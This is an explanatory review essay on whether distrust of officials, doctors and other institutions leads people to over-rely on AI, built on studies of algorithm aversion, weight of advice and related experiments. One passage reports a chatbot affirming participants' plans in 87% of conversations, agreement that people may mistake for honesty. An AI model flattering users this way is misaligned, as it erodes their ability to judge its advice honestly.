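# Does distrust of human institutions lead people to rely too much on AI?

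## The question, its terms and the two rival explanations

People now take many questions and decisions to artificial intelligence (AI) systems that once went only to officials, doctors, lawyers or bank staff. How much they want to use AI may depend on the humans it replaces, even though how well it serves them depends on the AI itself. Researchers in psychology, human-computer interaction and related fields have asked whether people who distrust human institutions rely on AI more than its reliability warrants, and some of their evidence suggests the opposite.

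Suppose a trader needs a small loan. She expects the loan officer at the state bank to ask for a bribe, and he may refuse her anyway. The bank now also lets her upload her papers to an app, where an AI system decides. She doesn't know how often its decisions are correct. She may still choose it because it can't ask her for money. Or she may avoid it because she thinks a bank with corrupt officers has probably bought a rigged system. Both responses are reasonable, but they lead to opposite predictions about where people will trust AI too much.

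The answer matters most in weak-governance settings, meaning places or sectors where authorities enforce rules poorly, citizens struggle to hold officials to account, and people have few ways to appeal or seek redress. An AI system used there may be imperfectly aligned, which means it sometimes behaves in ways its users or the public would not want, for reasons beyond a lack of skill. Catching those cases takes human oversight, the arrangements by which people can monitor, correct, override or stop a system. Oversight is weaker when users have stopped checking the system's output.

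### Trust, reliance and unreliable institutions

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a person, body or system will serve one's interests under uncertainty. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what they say or decide. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, makes much the same distinction, treating trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. It also cites earlier findings that people may accept advice despite reservations about the system that gives it. The trader could be doing this. If the app is her only way to get a loan without paying a bribe, she may rely on it completely but trust it very little, and a survey question about trust would not detect her reliance.

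Overreliance is harder to define. Researchers often define it by the result. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which looks at how studies measure reliance, gives the usual definition, that users over-rely when they accept incorrect AI advice and under-rely when they reject correct advice. *Show me the evidence* (2026) also counts handing a decision to an AI when doing so is inappropriate, and notes that overreliance need not come from too much trust. It can also come from simple error or a wish to escape responsibility for the decision.

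Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that defining overreliance by the result leads to contradictions. Suppose a person does better with an AI's help than without it, but worse than the AI would have done alone. She seems to under-rely, since following it more would have helped. Yet most of her mistakes may be wrong AI answers that she accepted, which by the usual definition makes her over-reliant.

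Guo and colleagues define the level of reliance as the probability that a decision-maker follows the AI when its recommendation differs from the human one. She over-relies if that probability is higher than it would be for an ideally rational decision-maker with the same information. They divide her losses into those from following the AI too often or too seldom overall and those from following it in the wrong cases. Two people may both side with the AI in 70% of disagreements, but one may still do much worse because she overrules it in the cases where it is right. They also measure each loss by how much the wrong choice worsens the result, so a wrong choice between two nearly equal sources counts for little.

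Someone whose institutions are bad may follow a decent AI because every other source is worse. She will sometimes accept its errors, but those errors alone don't show that she chose badly. Overreliance is therefore better understood as following a system's output when, given the system's reliability, checking it or using another source would have been the better choice. The ideal is calibrated trust, which *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes as reliance that tracks the system's actual reliability.

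Three related terms are easy to confuse with overreliance. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid when it is wrong, or to miss what it fails to flag, as when a clerk lets a forged payslip through because the screening software raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion means preferring a human's judgement to an algorithm's even when the algorithm performs at least as well. Algorithm appreciation means giving the same advice more weight when one believes it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) treats aversion and appreciation as dependent on context, and warns that unreflective appreciation may lead people to defer to an algorithm against their better judgement. Algorithm appreciation concerns identical advice under different labels, so a trader who prefers an AI to an official who takes bribes does not yet show it, because the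 trader expects the two to treat him differently.

Institutions also fail people in different ways. A corrupt loan officer may know the right decision but demand a bribe to make it. A biased one treats some groups worse without being bribed, and an incompetent one makes honest mistakes. Many places have no loan officer, or one who comes only one day a week.

These failures may not push people towards AI equally strongly. An AI appeals to people who face corrupt officials because it seems to have nothing to gain, and its accuracy has little to do with that appeal. People who face incompetent officials care mainly about accuracy, and they may well doubt that an office that loses files can run good software. Bias could work in either direction, since a person whom officials have repeatedly misjudged may hope for a neutral machine or expect one that has learned from the officials. Absence involves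 no distrust, since someone who thinks highly of doctors will still ask a chatbot if the nearest doctor is a day's travel away. Heavy use of AI in badly served regions is therefore weak evidence about distrust until somebody separates the people who avoid a nearby office from those who don't have one.

### How distrust could raise reliance on AI

The substitution account is the hypothesis that distrust of human institutions leads people to rely more on AI in their place. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas call a version of it "deferred trust" in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025). The substitution account rests on a comparison, a belief about motives and, for some people, the lack of any other option.

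The comparison is the least controversial part. The trader only needs to know whether the AI is better than the officer, so the AI looks better as the officer gets worse, even if the AI itself hasn't changed. Lee and Rich (2021), in *Who Is Included in Human Perceptions of AI?*, found something close to this in American healthcare. They measured how much 187 Black and white participants mistrusted the medical system's treatment of their own ethnic group. A week later, the participants read a scenario in which either a physician or an AI examined photographs of their skin for cancer. Participants with low mistrust trusted the physician's decision more than the AI's, by 5.78 to 4.98 on a seven-point scale. Among those with high mistrust, the scores were 5.01 and 4.66, and the difference was not statistically significant.

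The gap between trust in the physician and trust in the AI was less than half as large in the high-mistrust group, because trust in the physician was 0.77 points lower and trust in the AI was only 0.32 points lower. There is no sign in these figures that mistrust of doctors improved anyone's opinion of the AI. The scenario was imaginary and participants took no action, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have done about an actual mole.

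The belief about motives could lead people to rely on AI even more. If the trader thinks the officer is out for himself, a machine with no wants may seem like the solution. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) tested this belief in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, with experiments about companies that had put either an AI or a human in charge of keeping to ethical rules. In one, 299 participants read about a bank whose executives earned more when profits rose. They rated the AI's ulterior motives at 3.02 out of 7 and the human's at 4.36, and they thought better of the bank when the AI had the job (5.24 against 4.21).

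In another of their experiments, some of the 601 participants were told that the agent, human or AI, had earlier put financial gain ahead of ethical guidelines. Suspicion of the AI rose from 2.89 to 4.84, still below the 5.34 for the human after the same accusation. Willingness to buy from the company fell by about 1.3 points for both. People can evidently believe that an AI serves somebody's profits once they hear that it has done so, but they don't assume it beforehand.

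This preference has limits. The participants were mostly American consumers judging imaginary firms, a very different situation from borrowing at a loan office where everyone knows how large a bribe to pay. AI's advantage is also limited to one kind of task. Nyilasy and colleagues asked directly whether a human or an AI would bring more ethical results, on a scale where 100 meant a full preference for the AI. The average answer was 47 for upholding existing rules and 34 for deciding what the rules should be, so participants on average favored the human for both. Strictly applying the rules for a loan resembles the first task, while considering a plea for leniency after a bad harvest is closer to the second.

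The belief is also only partly true. An AI cannot take a bribe, but the manager who sets its approval threshold can, and so can the clerk who enters the applicant's income. Someone who uses the app instead of going to the officer avoids one person who could be bribed, but may not know about the others.

People who have no other option can rely on AI without making the comparison or holding the belief. They also lose a second opinion, which matters for checking AI's answers. The extreme case is what *Because AI is 100% right and safe* (Kapania, Siy and colleagues, 2022), a paper about India, calls AI authority, which is an AI system's power to influence people's actions even though there isn't adequate evidence of what it can do.

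The substitution account has a weaker and a stronger form. The weaker form predicts only that people will choose the AI more often as the human alternative gets worse. The stronger form predicts that they will also think more highly of the AI itself. Lee and Rich's results fit the weaker form but do not support the stronger one.

### How distrust could carry over to AI

On the transfer account, people who distrust an institution rely less on the AI it builds, buys or runs, because they judge the AI by the institution responsible for it. The trader's app belongs to the bank that employs the officer, and she has no independent way to check either.

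Reviews of research on public attitudes lend this some support. According to *Trust in AI* (2024), distrust of those who use AI for surveillance carries over to the technology, and people doubt both the algorithm's conclusions and what the company or government says about it. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports that in Taiwan low trust in government and commercial institutions was associated with lower trust in AI, and that cross-national work shows a similar pattern for national institutions generally.

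People subject to a decision have a further reason for suspicion. A lender, for example, can see what it loses when a borrower defaults, but not what it loses by turning away someone who would have repaid, and the person turned away bears most of that second loss. Knowles, Richards and colleagues (2022) argue in *Humble Machines* that organisations design AI systems around the losses they can see, so the systems refuse many trustworthy people to avoid a few untrustworthy ones. People then distrust AI, they argue, because they fear with good reason that it will wrongly judge them untrustworthy. One of their examples is the US state of Indiana, where a governor who considered the welfare system wasteful and fraudulent funded an automated system to move people off benefits. Thousands of people lost benefits they were entitled to.

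Knowles and colleagues offer this as a theory, and the Indiana case illustrates it but doesn't prove that it explains public distrust in general. The case does show a gap in the trader's reasoning. She was worried about bribes, but a system that can't be bribed could still be biased against people like her because its owner wanted it to be. The belief that a machine has no motive to cheat is therefore a poor guide to whether it serves her interests.

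The transfer account predicts that people who distrust a ministry will trust and use its AI less than others do, and that changing the operator's name will change their trust even if the software stays the same. It is less clear how far the distrust should spread. In a narrow version of the account, it stops at systems that people connect with the distrusted body, while in a broader version it extends to AI in general, perhaps because people who distrust their government don't expect it to regulate private companies properly. *Trust in AI* notes that distrust of government can underlie distrust of AI even in private applications.

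Both explanations could be true if they apply to different systems. Someone who thinks the land registry is corrupt might ask an independent chatbot about the law on her plot, which fits substitution, but refuse to use the registry's own automated service, which fits transfer. Both could even apply to a single system, if the trader dislikes the bank's app because it belongs to the bank but uses it to avoid the officer. Her trust in the app would then fall while her reliance on it rose.

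A survey in China gives partial evidence of how an AI's owner matters. In *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, Huang, Jia and Pan (2026) asked 405 people who had used both Chinese and foreign AI products about DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and ChatGPT, an American one. They distinguished emotional trust, such as willingness to share feelings and ideas with the system, from judgements of its competence. Among people with high trust in government institutions, DeepSeek led on emotional trust by 3.68 to 3.25 on a five-point scale. Among people with low institutional trust, it led by only 3.20 to 3.11. On competence, DeepSeek led by 3.81 to 3.62 in the high-trust group but had no lead in the low-trust group, where it scored 3.36 and ChatGPT scored 3.38.

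Distrust of institutions thus went with a larger drop for the home-grown model, as the transfer account implies. But ChatGPT's scores were also lower among distrustful respondents, who might have been expected to favour a foreign system because it was more distant from those institutions. That looks more like the broad version of transfer than like substitution. I would not give this result much weight, though, because the institutional trust scale measured trust in the government's handling of AI specifically, which makes some link with trust in AI almost automatic, and the sample leaned towards young students. The survey also did not compare either model with a human official, which is the comparison that matters for the substitution account.

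### Preferring the AI and failing to check it

The two accounts concern whether people turn to AI. Whether they then rely on it too much is a separate question, as an example with invented numbers shows.

The trader wants to know which of several loan schemes covers her. The local official gives the right answer 60% of the time, and an AI system does so 80% of the time. If she checks the AI's answer against the published rules, she catches half of its errors, which raises her accuracy from 80% to 90%. The check takes an afternoon, which she values at 5 points of accuracy, so the 10-point gain makes it worthwhile.

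Now suppose she believes that the AI is right 95% of the time. She expects only 5 errors in 100 questions, and expects a check to catch 2.5 of them. She decides that this isn't worth an afternoon and skips the check.

| Her choice | Real value, in points of accuracy less the cost of checking | Value she expects |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the official | 60 | 60 |
| Follow the AI without checking | 80 | 95 |
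| Follow the AI after a check | 85 | 92.5 |

She was right to leave the official, and gained 20 points by it. She was wrong not to check, and lost 5. Only the second decision is overreliance. (Had the AI been right just 50% of the time, leaving the official for it would have been overreliance as well.)

A check is worthwhile when the AI's error rate, multiplied by the share of errors the check catches, exceeds the value of the time spent checking. If the check catches half the errors and the time is worth 5 points, the break-even error rate is 10%, so anyone who believes the AI is right more than 90% of the time will skip the check. This assumes that checking never leads her to reject a correct answer. If it did so in 5% of the cases where the AI was right, she would lose 4 of the 10 points she gains from catching errors, and the check would only just be worth the afternoon.

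That rule doesn't depend on the official's 60% accuracy. If he were right only 30% of the time, or demanded a month's income for an answer, the case for switching to the AI would become overwhelming, but the case for checking the AI's answer would not change. Distrust of officials could therefore produce this kind of overreliance only through something other than the comparison between the official and the AI.

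One possibility is the stronger form of substitution, where a low opinion of officials inflates the estimate of the AI from 80% to 95%. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an economic model of the time that AI saves at work, shows how much time such an error can waste. In the model, workers always check less when they believe the error rate is lower. In one example, a worker who underestimates the AI's error rate tenfold seems to save about 12 minutes on each task, but ends up losing 33.5 minutes once the extra defects are counted. Overestimating the error rate by the same factor wastes only about a fifth as much time, because a needless check takes some time but a missed error may take a long time to repair.

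The other possibility is that bad institutions make checking harder. *Alignment Debt* (2025) lists the obstacles where resources are scarce: intermittent connections, expensive mobile data, few local reference sources, and journals and databases behind paywalls. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* cites research that found people rely on an AI more when checking its output takes more effort. Suppose the bank never published its rules and the trader can only ask around the market. Her check might catch a fifth of the AI's errors, which is worth 4 points, less than the 5 she loses by checking. She is then right to skip the check and isn't over-relying on the AI in any useful sense, even though one answer in five is still wrong. Publishing the rules would help her, but a warning that AI makes mistakes would not.

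This is why counting AI users reveals so little about overreliance. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates people who can solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or use the AI and verify its answer. It treats collective overreliance as a population giving up verification for unchecked acceptance. The trader has a fourth option, the official, and a study that records only whether she stopped consulting him can't show whether she now verifies the AI's answers or accepts them unchecked.

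### Evidence that could separate the accounts

The cleanest test varies the human adviser's honesty and the AI's operator independently. Researchers could keep the AI the same and tell some participants that the human adviser takes bribes. If those participants use the AI more than the others do, that supports substitution. Researchers could also keep the human adviser the same and vary whether a ministry or an outside body runs the AI. If participants use the AI less when the ministry runs it, especially if they distrust the ministry, that supports transfer. An experiment that did both would show which effect is larger, and whether an official's corruption makes people use his own ministry's AI less and competing AIs more.

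Surveys reach far more people but have built-in biases. Some respondents give high ratings to everything, which creates a link between trust in government and trust in AI even if neither influences the other. This makes the transfer account look stronger than it is. Questions that make people pick one adviser from a list favor the rival account, because people who avoid officials have to pick another adviser, and the AI's share rises even if no one trusts it more. Lee and Rich avoid this second problem by using separate ratings. Recording only the gap between physician and AI would have missed that trust in the AI was lower too.

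Interviews can reveal reasons that ratings don't, such as whether a person uses an AI because the officer is corrupt or because there isn't one. To find overreliance, though, researchers need cases where they know that the AI is wrong, that participants could have checked its answer, and how hard checking would have been. Ideally the same test would also vary the quality of the human alternative, because otherwise it can show that people follow bad advice but not that distrust contributed.

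Records of deployed systems are valuable because they cover choices people make with real money or health at stake. But a new system that replaces a corrupt office is usually faster and cheaper too, so people may switch to it for the shorter wait rather than because they distrust the office.

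## Experiments comparing advice from algorithms with advice from people

Psychologists have mostly studied reliance on algorithms by giving everyone the same advice, telling some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a person, and measuring how much each group follows it. This design is simpler than the one needed to separate the two accounts. The person is usually a stranger with nothing to gain, so the results show how people treat algorithms when they have no special reason to distrust the human. They provide the baseline for judging any effect of distrust.

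### How the experiments measure reliance

The participant first makes an estimate alone, such as the weight of a man in a photograph. She then sees an adviser's estimate and may revise her own, often with a small prize for accuracy. Researchers call this arrangement the judge-advisor system. They score it by the weight of advice, the share of the distance to the advice that she moves:

weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

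Suppose a participant first guesses 143 pounds, receives advice of 163, and settles on 152. She has moved 9 of the 20 pounds between her guess and the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.45. A score of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and a score of 1 means that she fully adopted it.

A participant advised by one randomly chosen person will generally do best by averaging the two estimates, which gives the advice a weight of 50%. People usually give it less, and *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) puts the typical weight in earlier research at 30–35%. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people, found that only information about the adviser's quality independently predicted the weight. Participants moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when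 it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good quality.

A poor reputation thus reduced people's use of an adviser's advice by only five points compared with a neutral one. People evidently keep using advisers they think little of, at least when the advice is free and no other adviser is available. However, the descriptions concerned how good the advice was likely to be, and a reputation for taking bribes might reduce use more.

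### Abandoning an algorithm after it errs

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) popularized the term "algorithm aversion". Participants had to bet money on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, and the experiments recorded this choice rather than the weight of advice. They also varied what participants had seen of the model and the human beforehand.

In one experiment, 361 people played a university admissions officer and predicted how well real business students had done, using data from their applications. Some first saw 15 of a model's forecasts and how each turned out. Others made 15 forecasts themselves and learned the results, some did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students.

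The model made better forecasts than people in all five experiments. Human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's in the student task, and 90–97% more in a task that involved ranking US states by airline passengers. Yet people who had watched the model work were less likely to bet on it than people who had never seen it. This was true even of participants who saw the model win (83% of the 741 who saw both forecasters perform). The result held when the alternative was another participant's forecasts, so pride in one's own judgement can't be the whole explanation.

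Confidence ratings suggest that seeing mistakes reduced people's confidence in the model more than their confidence in humans. In the admissions experiment, participants who had not seen the model's forecasts rated their confidence in it above 3 on a five-point scale, on average, while those who had seen them gave average ratings of about 2.5 to 2.6. Participants' confidence in their own forecasts hardly changed after they saw their own errors, which were larger than the model's.

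In the same experiments, participants also greatly overestimated the model, which matters more for overreliance. Before seeing any forecasts, participants in the larger airline experiment expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right. It could do this for only 6. People who had seen the model's forecasts still expected about 15. Those who had made forecasts themselves but never seen the model's expected about 25, so seeing its errors did the most to lower the estimate. Participants also expected far too much of human forecasters, so their overestimation was not specific to machines. But someone who starts with such high expectations has little reason to check an algorithm's output.

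That correction depends on people seeing the algorithm's errors. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms whose errors they don't see. The trader who applies for a loan through the bank's app learns whether it approved her, but not which of the applicants it refused would have repaid. People who live in places with fewer published records and working complaints systems will less often see the kind of mistakes that made these participants wary. The experiments didn't test this, but it follows fairly directly from the way seeing errors affected participants.

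Better algorithms may also weaken the effect. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up on statistical forecasting tasks, found that aversion disappeared as the AI's reported error shrank or the human's grew. The 2015 result is therefore poor evidence that people would stop using a modern system over an occasional error.

### Giving the same advice more weight

Logg and colleagues studied people who had seen no record of the advisers' performance. In each task, all participants got the same number as advice, and only the description of its source varied. The number was an average of many people's estimates, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it to people or to a simple algorithm.

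| Task | Weight given to "algorithm" | Weight given to human source |
|---|---|---|
| Guess a man's weight from a photograph | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predict a song's place in the charts | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict whom a stranger would find attractive | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The algorithm's advice had more influence than human advice even in matchmaking. The 119 academic researchers who tried to predict the matchmaking result for a prize expected, on average, that participants would favour the human advice.

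The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that the control groups in the 2015 experiments, who had seen no errors, either preferred the model or were indifferent. People seem to view algorithms fairly favorably at first, and less favorably after seeing them make mistakes.

The preference for the algorithm also depended on whose estimate it was up against. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task and asked 403 people whose estimate should determine their bonus. Of those choosing between an algorithm and another participant, 88% picked the algorithm, compared with 66% of those choosing between an algorithm and themselves. Confidence in the algorithm was almost the same in both groups, at 3.80 and 3.72 out of 5, but people were more confident in themselves than in a fellow participant.

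The algorithm's share rose by 22 points because the alternative looked worse, while people's opinion of the algorithm did not really change. The weaker form of the substitution account predicts this pattern. But here it comes from ordinary overconfidence, and nobody in the experiment had reason to suspect the other participant of anything.

Logg and colleagues compared how 301 members of the public and 70 US national security professionals used advice on a set of estimates and forecasts. Unlike the public, the professionals gave little weight to any advice, and when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. An official told to supervise an AI system may therefore rely on it too little, even if the citizens who use it rely on it too much.

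People can show algorithm appreciation and still rely on the algorithm far too little. In a further experiment, participants learned that the algorithm's advice drew on 314 people's estimates, while the human advice came from a single person. To be as accurate as possible, they should have adopted the algorithm's answer outright and moved halfway towards the person's. They moved 34% of the way towards the algorithm's answer and 24% of the way towards the person's.

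### What the pooled evidence says

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants to examine when people prefer AI to humans and when they don't. They propose that people prefer AI only if they see it as more capable than humans and think the task doesn't call for attention to them as individuals. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) lists fraud detection as a task where people tend to favour AI, and therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis as tasks where they resist it.

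People tended to prefer AI where both conditions held (d = 0.27) and preferred humans more strongly elsewhere (d = −0.50). (The statistic d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Values around 0.2 count as small and 0.5 as medium.) The preference for AI was also inconsistent. In an alternative analysis in the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, the average for tasks that met both conditions was 0.20, but four out of five new results would be expected to fall between −0.26 and 0.66. Many new experiments on these tasks would therefore find that people prefer the human.

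Under the framework, people choose AI when they believe it is more capable than humans. This seems to support the substitution account, since people served by less capable humans should then choose AI more often, but the analysis takes no account of the doctors or clerks a given participant deals with. MIT Sloan explains that a group of coders rated the AI's capability and the need for personalisation in each context. A woman whose local clinic routinely misdiagnoses people may think AI more capable than her doctor while the coders think the reverse, and the analysis cannot detect this.

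*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 participants and found a small average aversion to AI (d = −0.21). The aversion was smaller in more realistic studies and had shrunk almost to zero in the most recent years. Participants leaned towards the human when the human was an expert (−0.27) and had no preference when the human was a layperson (0.01). Most of this apparent aversion may therefore be respect for experts. People who have lost that respect could plausibly be neutral about AI rather than enthusiastic, although they may respond differently to a corrupt expert than to a layperson.

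Preferences also seem to depend on whether people have to act on the advice. Qin and colleagues found appreciation to be stronger in attitudes than in behaviour. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises another meta-analysis, in which people generally preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but rated human and AI advice equally when they only had to evaluate it.

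The two meta-analyses above that have published figures cover older systems. The newest articles in Qin and colleagues' collection date from 2022, and the other collection stops at 2023, so few of the participants had much experience of chatbots. More recently, in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest decided without discussing it.

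Participants rated the AI as much more trustworthy than the human adviser (d = 0.92) and its advice as more convincing. But average donations did not differ by a statistically significant amount. They were £25.8 after talking to the AI, £28.3 after talking to a person and £30.4 with no advice. One likely reason is that the AI and human advisers suggested nearly the same amounts when they suggested any. Advisers also have less to offer when people are deciding how much to donate, because there is no correct answer.

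The AI may have seemed so trustworthy because it affirmed participants' plans in 87% of conversations, while human advisers did so in 47%. Participants who felt that their adviser agreed with them, whether it was an AI or a person, also found it less manipulative. People looking for a source with no agenda might easily mistake this agreement for honesty.

### Beliefs about ability or dislike of algorithms

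An experiment that finds aversion leaves open whether people think the algorithm is worse or simply don't like it. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, offers a way to tell. In her model, an evaluator judges a piece of work after seeing who produced it and some evidence of its quality. Aversion is then the sum of two parts:

aversion = k × (believed human ability − believed algorithm ability) + (dislike of algorithms − dislike of humans)

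The factor k is the share of the evaluator's judgement that comes from her prior beliefs, and it falls towards zero as the evidence about the work itself improves. In an invented example, an evaluator initially rates humans 10 points above algorithms and dislikes neither. If her prior beliefs and the evidence count equally, k is 0.5 and her aversion to algorithms is 5 points. If the evidence counts nine times as much, k is 0.1 and her aversion is 1 point. If she also has 2 points of dislike for algorithms, her aversion is 7 points with the poorer evidence and 3 with the better evidence, and even perfect evidence cannot reduce it below 2. The part of her aversion that fades as quality becomes easier to see therefore comes from her beliefs, and the rest is dislike.

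Antoniou asked 349 people in the UK to judge whether five answers to economic questions were correct, and paid them £0.50 for each accurate judgement. The answers were the same whether they were labelled as coming from economists, labelled as coming from AI chatbots or given no source label. One group got questions with clear mathematical answers and the other got questions that called for judgement, where the label should have mattered more.

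The label made no significant difference in either group. This is unlikely to be because people thought less of the chatbots' ability but disliked economists more, since the two effects would have had to cancel out at both levels of evidence. A stronger objection is that each combination of question type and named source had fewer than 70 people. On the mathematical questions, Antoniou also used a generous margin, treating any gap under 1.5 on a scale from −5 to 5 as negligible. Her data are hard to reconcile with a large aversion, but the study could have missed a modest one.

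The model is useful beyond this experiment because it can also represent distrust of the bad official. Believed human ability falls if people think he is incompetent, and dislike of humans rises if they resent his demands for money. Either change makes the algorithm more attractive by comparison, but a clear record of the official's accurate decisions should weaken only the belief that he is incompetent, not the resentment of his demands for money.

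### Honest advisers, rich countries and good advice

None of these experiments put participants in that situation. In *Not all AI is created equal*, 355 of the 440 results came from comparisons with a human expert. In the other experiments, the human adviser was typically a fellow participant or an average of many, who had nothing to gain by misleading anyone. Apart from a few experiments with biased or partisan human deciders, this literature provides little evidence about advisers people have reason to distrust.

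The participants also come from a narrow range of places. Of the results in that meta-analysis with a recorded region, 167 came from America, 53 from Europe, 34 from Asia and none from Africa. Qin and colleagues compared countries and found that aversion was stronger where more people had degrees and used the internet, while appreciation was stronger where unemployment was low. The first finding is consistent with people in poorer countries turning to AI because their institutions are worse, but the second doesn't fit that explanation well. The supplement also lists no measure of corruption or institutional trust among the country characteristics tested.

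Reasons unrelated to officials may explain why people in some countries are more willing to rely on algorithms than people in others. *Is algorithm aversion WEIRD?* (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) compared countries in two studies. It measured familiarity with algorithms and uniqueness neglect, the worry that an algorithm will overlook what is particular to one's own case. Either could produce a gap between two countries whose civil servants are equally honest. To attribute such a gap to distrust, researchers would have to measure distrust in the same people.

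The weight of advice does not measure whether the advice was good. In the photograph task, the man weighed 164 pounds and the advice was 163, so people who gave it more weight did better. But Logg and colleagues also asked whether a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack before the end of 2016. The advice put the chance at 12%, and it happened on 29 December. Someone who started at 40% and moved halfway to the advice would have finished at 26%. Her weight of advice would have been 0.5, which looks sensible, but her error would have risen from 0.72 to 1.10 on the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst. If the word "algorithm" had persuaded her to move further, she would have shown more appreciation of algorithms and made a larger error.

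## Experiments that change how trustworthy the human alternative is

The substitution account is a causal claim, so researchers can test it by giving a random group of people a reason to distrust the human and seeing whether they turn to AI more often than everyone else. Random assignment matters because people who distrust doctors or officials also tend to differ from others in income, schooling and past treatment, any of which could affect how they feel about AI. Most experiments that come close to this test involve people who may be biased, and one involves party politics. In these experiments, researchers usually ask participants who should make a decision, not how far they would follow an AI's advice.

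### A central banker from the other party

DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025), in *Ad Machina*, used the fact that Donald Trump, a Republican, first appointed Jerome Powell to chair the US Federal Reserve and Joe Biden, a Democrat, later reappointed him. The researchers could therefore truthfully tell any Republican or Democrat that a president of their own party, or of the other party, had appointed Powell. In the summer of 2024, they asked about 2,500 Americans whether they would support letting AI set the Federal Reserve's base interest rate.

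People supported AI more when they heard that the other party's president had appointed Powell. Some became more willing to let an AI make a very important economic decision, even though Powell's record was the same in both versions and they had learned nothing about how well an AI would do so.

DiGiuseppe and colleagues report a "complier average causal effect" of over 45%. This is an estimate for only some of the respondents, the compliers, whose view of Powell's party changed because of what the survey told them. Other people already had a firm view of him or ignored the information. The standard calculation scales up the difference between the groups to allow for them:

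effect among compliers = difference in support for AI ÷ difference in the share who think the chair belongs to the other party

Suppose that 60% of the people who hear about the other party's president come to see Powell as an opponent, compared with 40% of those who hear about their own. The information has changed the view of 20% of people. If support for AI is 30% in the first group and 24% in the second, the difference is 6 points overall. Dividing 6 by 0.2 gives 30 points among the compliers. (These numbers are invented.)

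The 45% figure therefore overstates how much the information moved the public. It also assumes that the information affected support for AI only by changing which party people associated with Powell. That assumption could fail if, for example, hearing about his reappointment made people think he had done the job well. It is also unclear from the abstract whether 45% is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. Starting from 24%, support would reach about 35% in the first case and 69% in the second.

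The experiment also compared an opponent's appointee with an ally's, so some of the difference may come from people who felt reassured by their own party's choice and saw less need for AI, rather than from people who distrusted the other party's choice. Either way, people's views of the human changed how much they wanted the AI, as the weaker form of the substitution account predicts.

### Doctors who may treat some patients worse

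*Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making* (Bigman, Yam and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments with 2,819 people during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants imagined being ill and having to choose between two hospitals short of supplies. At one hospital a doctor decided which patients had priority, and at the other an algorithm did.

Some participants read about unequal outcomes before choosing. In the first experiment, they learned that African Americans made up 33% of Chicago's population but 72% of its COVID-19 deaths, and that white doctors tend to under-diagnose African American patients. Students in Singapore instead read that over 95% of the country's cases were among its lowest-paid foreign workers, who lived in crowded dormitories. The third experiment repeated the first with new participants. The table uses a scale from 1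 ("definitely" the doctor's hospital) to 5 ("definitely" the algorithm's).

| Participants | No mention of inequality | After reading about inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Black Americans, first experiment | 2.02 | 3.09 |
| White Americans, first experiment | 2.06 | 2.40 |
| Students in Singapore | 1.96 | 2.41 |
| Black Americans, third experiment | 2.05 | 2.60 |
| White Americans, third experiment | 2.00 | 2.17 |

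Even in the largest of these changes, Black participants in the first experiment only went from clearly preferring the doctor to having no preference on average.

The fourth experiment asked 860 Americans to pick one hospital and used a text that gave death rates by race without mentioning biased doctors. Reading the text raised the share choosing the algorithm from 19% to 26%. The share rose from 21% to 33% among Black, Latino and Indigenous participants, and from 17% to 20% among white participants, where the change was not statistically significant. After reading the text, about two-thirds of the minority participants still chose the doctor.

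These effects are real but somewhat fragile. In the third and fourth experiments, the overall effect was no longer significant at the usual level when Bigman and colleagues included participants who had failed their checks (p = 0.086 and 0.073). The first experiment produced a bigger effect, but the researchers told participants that doctors were biased and immediately asked them to choose between a doctor and an algorithm, so some may have guessed which answer the researchers expected.

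It is also unclear whether distrust of doctors caused the change. Bigman and colleagues measured trust in physicians in the third experiment as one possible explanation, but it did not account for the effect. Belief in doctors' authority fell from 3.34 to 3.05 among Black participants who read about inequality, but this drop accounted for only 0.06 points of the 0.55-point rise in their preference for the algorithm.

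The result from Singapore is similar. Reading about crowded dormitories moved students towards the algorithm, especially students who placed themselves lower on the social ladder, even though such dormitories spread the virus whether or not doctors are fair. *External attribution to economic inequality increases algorithm preference* (Wu, 2025) reports seven experiments with 961 people, in settings that included healthcare and recruitment. Participants preferred algorithmic decisions more when they attributed inequality to external factors. People may turn to algorithms because they feel that society is unfair, even if they have no particular complaint about the person the algorithm would replace.

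### Evaluators, officials and police officers

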